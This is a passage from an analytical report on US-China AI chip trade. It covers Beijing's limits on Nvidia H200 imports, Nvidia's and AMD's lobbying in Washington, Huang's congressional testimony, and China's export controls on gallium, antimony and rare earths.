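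The Pentagon lists all four as companies that support China's military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Tencent's total is twice the 75,000 that The Next Web gave as each buyer's limit, perhaps because it includes AMD chips or more than one licence. In July, Washington also cleared the server maker Maginfra and a unit of the telecoms firm ZTE to buy H200s, according to Forkast.

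None of these figures shows how many chips reached China. Orders are also a poor guide, because a company that expects rationing may ask for more than it needs, and several suppliers may apply for licences to serve the same customer.

| What the figure counts | Amount | Period | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H200s that Chinese companies ordered | More than 2 million | Around the end of 2025 | ServerNews, Forkast |
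| Nvidia and AMD chips in US licence applications | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 | Reuters |
| Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington approved | 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 | Reuters |
| H200s that Beijing might approve | Fewer than 200,000 | Reported July 2026 | CNA |
| Nvidia's Hopper sales to China | $2.4 billion, or about 89,000 chips if all were H200s at $27,000 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | The Straits Times |
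| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 | CNA |

When both governments cap the quantity, Nvidia can lawfully sell no more than the lower cap, so a higher chance of US permission does not always add to expected sales, as it did in the earlier model. Washington's cap was 879,000 chips, including AMD's, while Beijing's was probably below 200,000. If so, doubling US approvals would not have increased H200 sales. Nvidia could have sold more only if Beijing had raised its quota or Washington had allowed a chip that Beijing wanted more.

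### What Chinese buyers want

Chinese companies want the chips despite their government's reluctance. They ordered about three times the 700,000 H200s Nvidia then had in stock. ByteDance alone planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed it, up from 85 billion yuan in 2025.

The shortage has pushed up prices. One of Reuters' sources said that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the barred Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

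ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, Reuters reported in October. These cards are weaker than the H200 and comply with US rules. Orders this large suggest that the companies will buy almost any Nvidia product they think both governments might allow. The orders do not mean that any cards have been delivered, and Beijing stopped the RTX Pro 6000D after companies had started testing it.

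### What Chinese chipmakers can supply

Huawei, with its Ascend processors, is the main domestic alternative, and Cambricon is a smaller one. American estimates of their output are low. In July 2025 Representative John Moolenaar argued that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's chips, would produce only 200,000 Ascend 910B processors that year. His figure assumed that SMIC's capacity had not grown since 2024.

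That December, Moolenaar claimed that Huawei's apparent progress came from a chip made with parts it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected its next chip to be worse because Huawei would have to rely on Chinese factories (Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). Chris McGuire, a former US official, calculated that Huawei could not catch up even if it made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The 2025 figure is double the highest public estimate, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*.

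Both men oppose selling advanced chips to China, and low estimates of Chinese chip output help their case. But even McGuire's generous figure for 2026 is only about equal to the number of H200s Chinese companies ordered, and Huawei's chips are generally weaker. Unless the estimates are badly wrong, China cannot quickly replace Nvidia's chips at the scale its companies want.

China can replace Nvidia's chips sooner for inference than for training, because training a large model requires thousands of connected chips to run reliably for months, while a company can spread inference over many smaller groups of chips. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, said in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle many inference tasks. He expected existing H20s and H200s to sustain Chinese companies' current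 operations for another six to twelve months, and thought the real difficulty would come when they need larger clusters to train new models. Global Times is a state newspaper with a reason to sound confident, so his admission about training is more credible than his optimism about inference.

People on both sides cite the example of DeepSeek, the company behind China's best-known AI model. In August 2025 it released V3.1, a version of its model with a feature that improved performance on Chinese chips. In April 2026 it announced a shift to Huawei's chips, six days after Huang called that prospect "a horrible outcome" for the United States.

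The move shows that a leading Chinese developer thinks it can build on Huawei's hardware, but not that it would choose to if it could buy freely. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips, and that it returned to Nvidia's for training after repeated technical failures. In July 2026, three months after DeepSeek's announcement, officials reportedly told it and other companies that they could buy H200s. DeepSeek may well be using Huawei's chips for the work they do well while still wanting Nvidia's for the rest, which is roughly what Beijing's quota requires of every company.

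### Retaliation, bargaining or industrial policy

Beijing's limits do not appear to be mainly a response to US restrictions, because they tended to tighten when Washington relaxed its controls. The guidance against the H20 came weeks after Washington reopened sales, and the data-centre guidance came days after the Busan truce, while MOFCOM was suspending other countermeasures. Beijing then began to admit H200s in the summer of 2026, a few months after a House committee had approved the chip-tracking bill that had supposedly alarmed the CAC.

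Retaliation remains a plausible motive for China's limits on H20 purchases in August 2025, when officials were reacting to Lutnick's remarks and the tracking proposal. But later events give little reason to expect that Washington could reopen the market just by dropping the tracking bill and choosing its words better, as it could if retaliation were the main motive.

Bargaining explains more of China's refusal to buy the H20. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms need to make their own AI chips. Trump was also saying publicly that he might allow a version of Blackwell. If Beijing expected a better offer, it had reason to turn down the H20, and four months later Trump offered a chip six times as powerful. Nvidia's lobbying and the truce may fully explain that offer, but officials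 in Beijing could still conclude that refusing had worked.

On this reading, a large enough concession would reopen the market, but Washington would have to ask for purchases in return. It appears to have obtained no commitment to buy when it allowed the H200. The concession Beijing reportedly wanted also has a drawback for Nvidia, because more memory for Huawei would mean more Chinese chips and fewer orders for American ones. Permission to sell Blackwell chips would suit Nvidia much better, but the Trump administration never agreed to it.

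Industrial policy best explains the details of these limits. The quota directs Nvidia's chips to training, where Chinese products are weakest, and keeps inference for Huawei and Cambricon. The proposal to bundle H200s with domestic chips would have had a similar effect, and the data-centre guidance guarantees sales to Chinese suppliers whatever Washington does. Guaranteed customers help a new chipmaker in a way that subsidies alone can't, because developers improve its software only when they have to use it. Lutnick also concluded that Beijing was steering investment towards Huawei, but he had an interest in saying so because it shifted blame for the missing sales away from his department's terms.

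If this is right, US concessions can affect which chips China imports but have little effect on how many. Beijing will allow imports of the chips its own industry cannot yet supply, and fewer of them as Chinese production grows. It might set a larger quota for a stronger chip for a few years. Moolenaar's proposal to license only chips slightly better than China's own would lead to a smaller quota, because Beijing loses least by refusing those chips.

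Fear of being cut off also gives China a reason to limit purchases. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a research institute under China's commerce ministry, told Global Times of US export controls that Washington "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". Chinese planners who believe this will discount any concession that this administration or the next could withdraw. Washington would have to offer something harder to reverse than a BIS licence, and it is hard to see what that could be while Congress is trying to restrict chip sales by law.

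These motives can operate together, and the agencies involved may disagree. The evidence suggests that Beijing mostly wants to protect its chip industry and limit its dependence, and that bargaining affects when it lets chips in. The way Beijing releases the stock in Hong Kong could help to separate these motives. If it releases those chips soon after a US concession on something else, such as memory or chipmaking tools, that would greatly strengthen the case that it is using them to bargain. If it releases them in batches as Chinese companies run short of training capacity, its decisions probably depend less on Washington's offers than on Huawei's output.

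## What Nvidia and AMD asked of Washington

From August 2025, a US licence no longer assured Nvidia or AMD of a sale in China, yet both companies kept asking Washington for licences. They had wanted Chinese customers long before any Chinese agency acted against them, so Beijing's purchase limits can't be the reason they lobby. But the limits may explain part of what Nvidia asked for, especially its request to sell a better chip, and they gave Nvidia and its critics new evidence to argue over.

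| Date | Request | Where the firm made it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | Nvidia: clearer limits on the chips it could sell | Talks with the commerce secretary | Nvidia sold the H20 from 2024 |
| Early 2024 | AMD: sale of a weaker chip made for China | Commerce Department | Officials blocked it |
| April to July 2025 | Nvidia and AMD: renewed sales of the H20 and MI308 | White House, Congress, investor calls | Washington reopened licensing in July |
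| Autumn 2025 | Nvidia: sale of a chip stronger than the H20 | President Trump | H200 opening on 8 December |
| September to December 2025 | Nvidia: removal of the GAIN AI Act from the defence act | Senators and the press | Congress left it out |
| Early 2026 | Nvidia: relayed Chinese customers' views on the H200 sale conditions | Commerce and other agencies | Unknown |
| December 2026 | Nvidia: no blanket ban on sales | House and Senate committees | Bills still before Congress |

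### Designing chips to fit the rules

For the first two years Nvidia needed little from Washington except clear limits, because it could design a chip to fall below each new one. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, threatened to change the limits "the very next day" after such a redesign. She softened within about a week. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt softens stance on Nvidia selling AI GPUs to China* quotes her saying that Nvidia "can, will, and should sell AI chips to China", apart from the most powerful ones. Huang assured her that Nvidia would follow the rules.

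AMD also designed a weaker processor for China, but US officials blocked the sale, as Fortune (2024) reported in March. AMD did not immediately comment.

Neither company had yet faced Chinese retaliation over its AI chips. SAMR did not open its Nvidia case until December 2024, and Chinese companies could buy the chips they wanted. Both companies wanted the sales because they were profitable.

### The fight over the H20

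On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of the chips that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next, on top of the $4.5 billion charge. AMD's MI308, also designed to comply with the rules, needed a licence too. According to Quartz's *The new bottleneck in the AI race*, AMD took an $800 million charge.

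Nvidia at first defended its conduct. It told a House committee that had just opened an investigation into its Chinese sales that it followed the government's directions "to the letter", as NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia says it follows export laws ‘to the letter'* reported. It also pointed to its American jobs, its taxes and its contribution to reducing the trade deficit, Trump's stated reason for the tariffs he had announced that month.

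Within weeks Nvidia had a better argument, which was that the restrictions could make Huawei's chips more competitive. Nvidia executives discussed this with the House Foreign Affairs Committee in a closed-door meeting, according to Today Headline's *Nvidia raises concerns about Huawei’s growing AI chip capabilities with US lawmakers*. Nvidia's public statement about the meeting mentioned AI infrastructure and American manufacturing but not Huawei. By 28 May Huang was making the Huawei case openly. He told investors that the issue was "whether one of the world's largest AI markets will run on American platforms", according to The Standard. On the same call he criticized one of Trump's decisions and praised another, the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule.

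AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, asked for the same relief in milder terms. She told CNBC that there should be "a balance" between export controls and the widest possible adoption of American technology, Tom's Hardware reported.

Washington reopened licensing for both chips in July. AMD applauded the administration's progress "in advancing trade negotiations", according to RTTNews' *AMD to resume AI chip shipments to China*. That wording hints at a cause other than lobbying. Lutnick also tied the reopening to a deal on Chinese magnets. The companies had asked for the change, but it may have suited Trump's bargaining with Beijing anyway.

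In return, the administration wanted 15% of the revenue. Beijing's guidance soon made the payment almost irrelevant to Nvidia, but AMD accepted it readily. In December 2025, Su said AMD had licences for some MI308s and was prepared to pay the 15% if it shipped them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025).

### Asking for a better chip

When Beijing turned against the H20, Nvidia used the refusal as a reason to ask Washington for looser controls. Before meeting Republican senators in December 2025, Huang said to reporters of chips degraded for China, "They won't accept that" (Fortune (2025)). Trump allowed H200 sales to China five days after Huang's visit to the Capitol.

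This is the clearest case of a Chinese measure shaping a request to Washington. Under the earlier model, a firm that expects Beijing to refuse a weak chip and accept a strong one should lobby for permission to sell the strong one, as Nvidia did. But Nvidia would have preferred to sell the stronger chip anyway, because it earns more from it, and it was already working on a version of Blackwell for China when Beijing issued its guidance in August 2025. Beijing's refusal probably strengthened Nvidia's argument more than it changed what the company wanted.

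Nvidia's forecasts to investors support this reading. The company left data-centre sales to China out of its outlook while Huang was still pressing for permission to make them. He would have had little reason to use up the president's goodwill on this if Nvidia had expected Beijing to keep the market shut for good. Huang seems to have wanted US permission in place in case Beijing changed its mind.

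### Bills that would put American buyers first

Chipmakers faced a different threat from the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote and the Senate included in its version of the defence act in the autumn of 2025. Before sending advanced chips to China and other countries of concern, a company would have had to certify that American customers had been given the first chance to buy them.

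Nvidia had more orders than it could fill. If any American buyer with an unfilled order could claim priority, Nvidia might never be able to make the certification, and the bill would work as a ban for as long as the shortage lasted. Large American buyers stood to gain, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft supported the bill. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones and that the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist.

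On 3 December 2025, Huang met members of the Senate Banking Committee and pushed them to drop a provision that would make it harder to sell chips to China, almost certainly this one, according to The National (2025). Around the time of the meeting, he told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". He endorsed the bill's aim but asked senators to remove the means of enforcing it. His position is consistent only if Nvidia already puts American customers first without a law, which outsiders can't easily check.

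Congress left the act out of the final package. House leaders had signalled this before Huang's meeting at the Capitol, so the meeting was probably not decisive. His success was also partial, because Nvidia avoided the statute but became subject to the licence conditions of January 2026. Those conditions also protect American buyers' supply, though an administration can change them without Congress.

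Later proposals would restrict the sales themselves. In December 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to stop Commerce from licensing chips more powerful than those China could already buy. The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 and which is now part of the defence package, would let Congress review and block chip licences much as it can block arms sales. None of these bills depends on what Beijing does, and Nvidia's case against them would be much the same if China had never retaliated.

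Lobbying filings capture only a small part of this effort. Nvidia disclosed well under $1 million of spending in 2024 and roughly a few million dollars in 2025, compared with the $8 billion of sales it expected to lose in a single quarter. The filings leave out other ways of winning favour. Huang told senators in December 2026 that he had donated $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at the president's Florida estate, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He had also been regularly deleting messages, including those he exchanged with the president, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). He has promised to keep them from now on, but the record of what he asked for in 2025 may be permanently incomplete.

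### The argument that controls help Huawei

Huang made his case most fully at the Center for Strategic and International Studies on 3 December 2025 (CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025)). By his count, China has half of the world's AI researchers, and they will write software for whatever chips they can get. Without American chips, he argued, they would build a complete Chinese alternative, from processors to applications. A protected home market would give Huawei the scale to cut its costs. China would then export the whole package, and other countries would come to depend on it as they now depend on Nvidia's.

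He also said that the chip industry outside China grows by 20 to 30% a year, while China's has been doubling. If both rates held, with 25% for the rest of the world, a tenfold lead over China would shrink by a factor of 1.6 every year and disappear in about five years.

The weakest step in the argument is the first, which assumes that US controls are what protects Huawei. Beijing also protects Huawei, through its data-centre guidance and its H200 quota. The growth figures are questionable too. Huang gave no source for them, an industry that doubles from a small base for a few years may not be able to keep doing so, and Chinese factories need machines that Washington and its allies restrict.

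He cited Huawei's success in 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, as a precedent. He said US policy had isolated the company inside China, where it had a billion phone users to itself and grew large enough to export. But Huawei's growth and expansion abroad mostly came before the US restrictions. It was already the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, with big sales in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, when Washington put it on the Entity List in 2019.

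The claim about software is stronger. Developers who have built on CUDA for years find it hard to leave, and every Chinese company that has to move to Huawei's tools helps improve them. Those improvements will outlast any single generation of chips. A critic of Huang's position has to accept this drawback and argue that delaying China's access to computing outweighs it.

Pottinger (2026), who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made that argument to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026. Huang had said China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in AI. Pottinger replied that Beijing had just set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014, and that a country so close to the leader would not need to spend that much. He thought China was falling further behind in computing power and said Chinese developers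 openly acknowledged it. Subsidies on that scale also suggest China would be building its own industry with or without competition from Nvidia.

### What Beijing's refusals prove

Both sides of this debate cite the Chinese purchase limits. Huang joked at the Washington event that Nvidia might be "the first company in history that has been banned on both sides", and argued that the United States had given up the world's second-largest technology market. He concluded that Washington had offered too little, too late. By May 2026 he was saying that China had "all the chips they need" and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

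The first of those remarks is hard to believe, given the size of Chinese companies' H200 orders and the rise in server prices later that year. China had enough chips to carry on, but far fewer than its companies wanted.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws the opposite lesson. In a January 2026 blog post he wrote that "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips", because China would develop its own industry "one way or another". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* quotes him adding that this will take China many years, and that American chips would give it "a big boost during that time". In his view, the sales bring no lasting influence, so Washington gives up an advantage in exchange for Nvidia's revenue. Amodei has an interest as well, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers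 who would benefit from more chips. Nvidia has a financial interest on both sides, since it agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

Huang counters that refusing to compete guarantees the result Amodei predicts. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). In his December 2026 statement to Congress, he argued that a ban on all sales would push China to build up its own industry faster.

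Huang and Amodei agree that China will have a chip industry but disagree about whether American sales would slow it. Beijing's tight rationing of Nvidia's chips supports Huang on one point, because officials would hardly impose it if they didn't think free competition would hurt Huawei. But the rationing also undermines his remedy, because Beijing has every reason to let in only as many American chips as its own industry can't replace. Huawei would then keep its customers while Chinese developers got the training capacity they lack, which is the outcome Amodei fears. For Huang's policy to work, Washington would have to allow the sales and also persuade Beijing to open its market, and Nvidia's lobbying in Washington can only achieve the first.

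### The halt in shipments

Nvidia and AMD both sought permission to keep selling AI chips to China after Washington imposed licence requirements on Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in April 2025. Nvidia argued that the restrictions would help Chinese competitors, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told a Senate committee that customers without access to American technology would turn to alternatives. In July 2025, after Washington signalled that it would allow H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors and publicly opposed proposals to require kill switches or other built-in controls, arguing that they would create security vulnerabilities and undermine trust in US technology.

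Five days later Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" its licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The same day the board set up a committee on national security and export controls. The board's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). He also said the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but it reinstated him on 23 November after Trump lobbied for him.

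Nvidia may have halted H200 shipments for practical and political reasons, rather than because people who disagreed with Huang's policy reversed it between the resignation and the return. Chinese authorities had largely refused deliveries of the chip before the halt, according to Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose remarks to TechCrunch appear in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). With a large stock already held up in Hong Kong, there was little point in shipping more. Nvidia also had an obvious political reason to stop, because its chief executive had just left over a scandal involving China.

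Events after Huang's return count against the idea that the policy was his alone. He was the most prominent advocate of chip sales to China, and his statement to Congress on 1 December still defended them, but Nvidia had not announced an end to the halt by 4 December. Eleven days may be too short for a change, though, and resuming sales in the week of three congressional interviews would have been reckless. Beijing's approval is a better thing to watch than who runs Nvidia, since the company could not sell many chips without it.

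The halt also cost little. Kress said on the same call that the new US rule on renting chips abroad would not reduce Nvidia's revenue, because other customers were waiting for its newest chips. The model allowed for this case, in which a seller with more orders than it can fill loses little when one buyer drops out. In December 2025 Huang told his Washington audience that "you're not going to replace China". He was talking about a lasting position in a market, and Kress about sales over the next few quarters, so both may be right.

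### Before Congress in December 2026

Huang answered questions from House committee leaders for nearly twelve hours on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, did the same for nine and a half hours the next day. On 3 December Huang appeared publicly before the Senate Banking Committee.

Huang softened his tone on export controls but changed little of his position. The central phrase of his written statement to Congress was "national security must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). Within those boundaries, he wrote, America is stronger when its companies "compete — and win". He told senators that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*.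 Nvidia had said almost the same in April 2025, and Huang had told reporters in December 2025 that he supported export controls. He still opposed a blanket ban.

In May 2025 Nvidia mocked Anthropic's account of chip smuggling as "tall tales", and in November 2025 Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that senators read the November statement back to him. He now conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted any.

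Teter's interview did further damage because Huang had described him as responsible for export compliance, and Teter said that he wasn't. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that Nvidia probably had the controls of "a video game chip-making company", according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Two days before the interview, Nvidia had announced that it would hire a chief compliance officer.

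Bauerle Danzman's theory holds that a firm uses up credibility when it opposes a rule that politicians treat as a matter of security. Nvidia used up much of its credibility in 2025 and won the H200 opening. In December 2026 it was asking the same committees to trust its judgement on the next set of rules. Trump still supported Nvidia, but he can't stop Congress from passing a law unless he is willing to veto it.

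### Edits from Chinese customers

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of Teter's testimony, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for their views, and the Chinese companies supplied edits. Teter then joined a call with US government agencies to convey the Chinese companies' position. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, adds that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Teter the proposed conditions and asked him to join the call and summarise the companies' input.

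On this account, Chinese companies helped shape what an American firm told its own government about a security rule. Three of the four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that support China's military. They had influence because they could refuse to buy, and a licence with conditions that customers won't accept produces no sales. That gave Nvidia a commercial reason to pass on their views. In the model's terms, a condition that lowers b can cost a firm more than a lower chance of getting the licence.

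Kessler's involvement makes the episode look less like covert lobbying. A regulator who wants Chinese buyers to follow screening and compliance procedures has some reason to ask whether they can, and the seller is the natural person to ask. Companies often consult customers about draft rules, but it is unusual to do so when the rule is meant to limit what those customers can do with the product.

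Nothing in the summary suggests that the Chinese government took part. The companies may have cleared their edits with officials, since they need Beijing's permission to import the chips, or they may simply have wanted less paperwork. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the changes, and none of the companies immediately commented. Passing on a customer's view does not commit Nvidia to it, although Nvidia plainly wanted conditions that its customers could accept. If the committee published the edits, anyone could compare them with the conditions Commerce imposed, which would settle much of this.

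Even a damaging answer would tell us little about retaliation, because Alibaba and ByteDance were buyers bargaining over terms, and they wanted the chips that Beijing was keeping out. If they pushed for looser conditions, their interests matched Nvidia's and conflicted with their own government's policy of rationing.

Some lawmakers suspect that personal ties also shaped Nvidia's position. John Moolenaar wants to know whether Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive influenced "Nvidia's philosophy" on China. No public evidence shows that it did, and Nvidia's sales are enough to explain its position.

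### How AMD's position differs

AMD wants most of what Nvidia wants, and it benefits when Nvidia gets it. The January 2026 rule that opened the way for the H200 also covered AMD's MI325X. But Su has said much less in public than Huang about Huawei, the AI race or whether export controls are wise. She asked for balance in 2025, thanked the administration when it reopened licensing, and agreed to the 15% payment while lawyers were still arguing that it might be unconstitutional.

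AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has been as attentive to Beijing as to Washington. In December 2025, after AMD had received its licences, she met China's ambassador to the United States to discuss AMD's business in China (MLex, *AMD CEO meets China's ambassador after winning US approval*, 2025). On 18 May 2026, two days after Trump's state visit, she met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Beijing and pledged to expand AMD's operations and investment in China (The Next Web, *AMD's Lisa Su meets China's vice premier in Beijing*, 2026).

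The model predicts this order because Beijing's consent is worth more to a company once Washington has approved its sales. But Huang flew to Beijing in April 2025, days after Washington stopped Nvidia's H20 sales, when the model implies he had the least to gain there. Chief executives visit large markets for many reasons, and two companies are too few to test the model.

AMD's caution may reflect its other sales in China. Customers there and in Hong Kong accounted for about $6.2 billion in 2024, or 24% of its revenue, and much of that came from ordinary processors for computers and servers. Chinese guidelines already discourage government offices from buying those processors. Beijing could extend the guidelines to other buyers at any time, so AMD would risk an existing business by taking the lead in a public dispute over AI chips. Nvidia had less to protect after Beijing turned away its data-centre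 chips, so Huang risked less by speaking out.

A simpler explanation for Su's quietness is that Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. Lawmakers write their bills with Nvidia in mind, and AMD gets most of the benefit of Huang's lobbying without facing the same scrutiny in hearings. Su would have good reason to stay quiet even if AMD sold nothing in China besides AI chips.

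## Export bans on minerals and the bargain between the two governments

Nvidia and AMD need Beijing's consent to sell their chips in China, so Beijing can put pressure on them directly. When Beijing withholds minerals, the pressure falls mainly on the US government. A magnet shortage stops car factories and delays weapons, and officials in Washington then have to decide whether the export control that provoked it is worth keeping. China has won more concessions on export controls by withholding minerals than through its antitrust cases, and chip firms have played little visible part in winning them.

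### What the minerals do and why China can withhold them

Manufacturers combine gallium with arsenic or nitrogen to make chips for radar, phone radios and power supplies. Germanium is used in infrared lenses, optical fibre and satellite solar cells, and chip factories add small amounts to silicon to speed up transistors. Antimony hardens ammunition and makes plastics fire-resistant. "Superhard materials" are mainly synthetic diamond, which is used to cut and polish the silicon wafers that chips are made on.

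The rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. The strongest permanent magnets contain neodymium, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep them working at high temperatures. These magnets are used in the motors that drive electric cars, many of the small motors in any car, the mechanisms that move missiles' steering fins, and the parts of chipmaking machines that position silicon discs. Yttrium protects the inner walls of the machines that etch circuits. A finished AI processor contains almost no rare earths, so chipmakers depend on them mostly through their tools and suppliers.

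Gallium and germanium are by-products. Refiners extract germanium from zinc ore and coal ash, and gallium while processing bauxite for aluminium, so a country needs a large aluminium industry to make much gallium. China has the largest, and its refiners sold gallium so cheaply in the 2010s that producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making it. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony. China also makes over 90% of the world's processed rare earths and rare-earth magnets, according to Morrison Foerster.

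The gallium market is small. The world produced about 760 tonnes of the low-purity metal in 2024, by the Survey's estimate. At $1,000 a kilogram, several times the price before China's controls, that output would be worth $760 million, less than Nvidia's data-centre business takes in on an average day. China therefore gives up little revenue by withholding gallium. Most buyers could afford to pay far more for it, but running out would do them serious harm.

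### Seven measures since 2023

| Announced | Chinese measure | What came just before | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch limits on chipmaking machines, 30 June | In force |
| 20 October 2023 | Licences for more kinds of graphite | US chip rule, 17 October | In force |
| 15 August 2024 | Licences for antimony and superhard materials | No single US step | In force |
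| 3 December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | US controls on memory and tools, 2 December | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| 4 February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, indium and three other metals | US tariff of 10%, the same day | In force |
| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | US "reciprocal" tariffs, 2 April | In force |
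| 9 October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, for related technology and for some foreign-made goods | US Affiliates Rule, 29 September | Paused until 10 January 2027 |

Four of these measures came within ten days of a new American or Dutch export control. Two followed tariffs, so a firm can't assume that restraint on chip controls alone would prevent further limits on mineral exports.

A licence requirement can have the same effect as a ban, though the harm is less visible. The Chinese exporter has to tell the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) who will use the material and for what, and the ministry can take 45 working days to decide. Officials can slow approvals without publishing anything. Reuters reported that Chinese customs recorded no shipments of gallium or germanium metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024, although the country had been among the five largest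 buyers a year earlier. The December 2024 ban mostly formalised an existing stoppage.

The first clause of that ban forbids exports of any dual-use item to US military users or for US military purposes. Under the second, MOFCOM in principle refuses licences to export the four materials to the United States and checks graphite shipments more strictly (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The announcement also made foreign companies liable if they passed Chinese material on to American buyers.

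### Rules that reached foreign-made goods

The October 2025 rules went further by copying the American practice of controlling goods made abroad. According to Pillsbury (2025), a US law firm, China had never tried to apply its Export Control Law outside its territory in this way. Certain foreign-made products, such as magnets, would have needed a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if the maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology. A Japanese magnet worth $50 would have met that threshold with five cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The equivalent American rule usually applies to exports to China only when US content reaches 25%.

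MOFCOM would also have reviewed case by case any rare earths meant for making logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the machines that produce them. Morrison Foerster noted similar limits on AI uses. Every leading chip factory outside China would have depended on Chinese officials for some of its supplies. The truce suspended the rule on foreign content before it was due to take effect on 1 December 2025, so nobody knows how strictly MOFCOM would have applied it.

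### Prices, detours and substitutes

Antimony prices rose sharply before the US-specific ban began. According to the price agency Argus, antimony trioxide cost $39,000 a tonne in Rotterdam by 28 November 2024, ten weeks after the licence requirement took effect. That was 228% more than at the start of the year.

American buyers then began getting minerals through third countries. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, about as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony. Beijing had announced a campaign against mineral smuggling that May. These indirect purchases keep factories running, but at higher prices and with the risk that Chinese officials will trace the shipments and punish the supplier.

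Stockpiles helped unevenly. In July 2023 the Pentagon said that it held a reserve of germanium but none of gallium.

Designers can replace gallium in some products, such as power electronics, where they can use silicon carbide. The US Geological Survey says gallium arsenide has no effective substitute in many military circuits. BMW and Renault build some electric motors without permanent magnets, but no carmaker can redesign a car in the weeks before its magnet stocks run out.

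New suppliers take years to establish. In October 2025 the United States and Australia announced a gallium refinery in Western Australia with a capacity of 100 tonnes a year, about an eighth of world output in 2024. If Clayton and colleagues are right that a supplier's power grows disproportionately as it nears total control of supply, even that one plant would greatly reduce China's power over gallium buyers.

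### What carmakers, weapons makers and chipmakers lost

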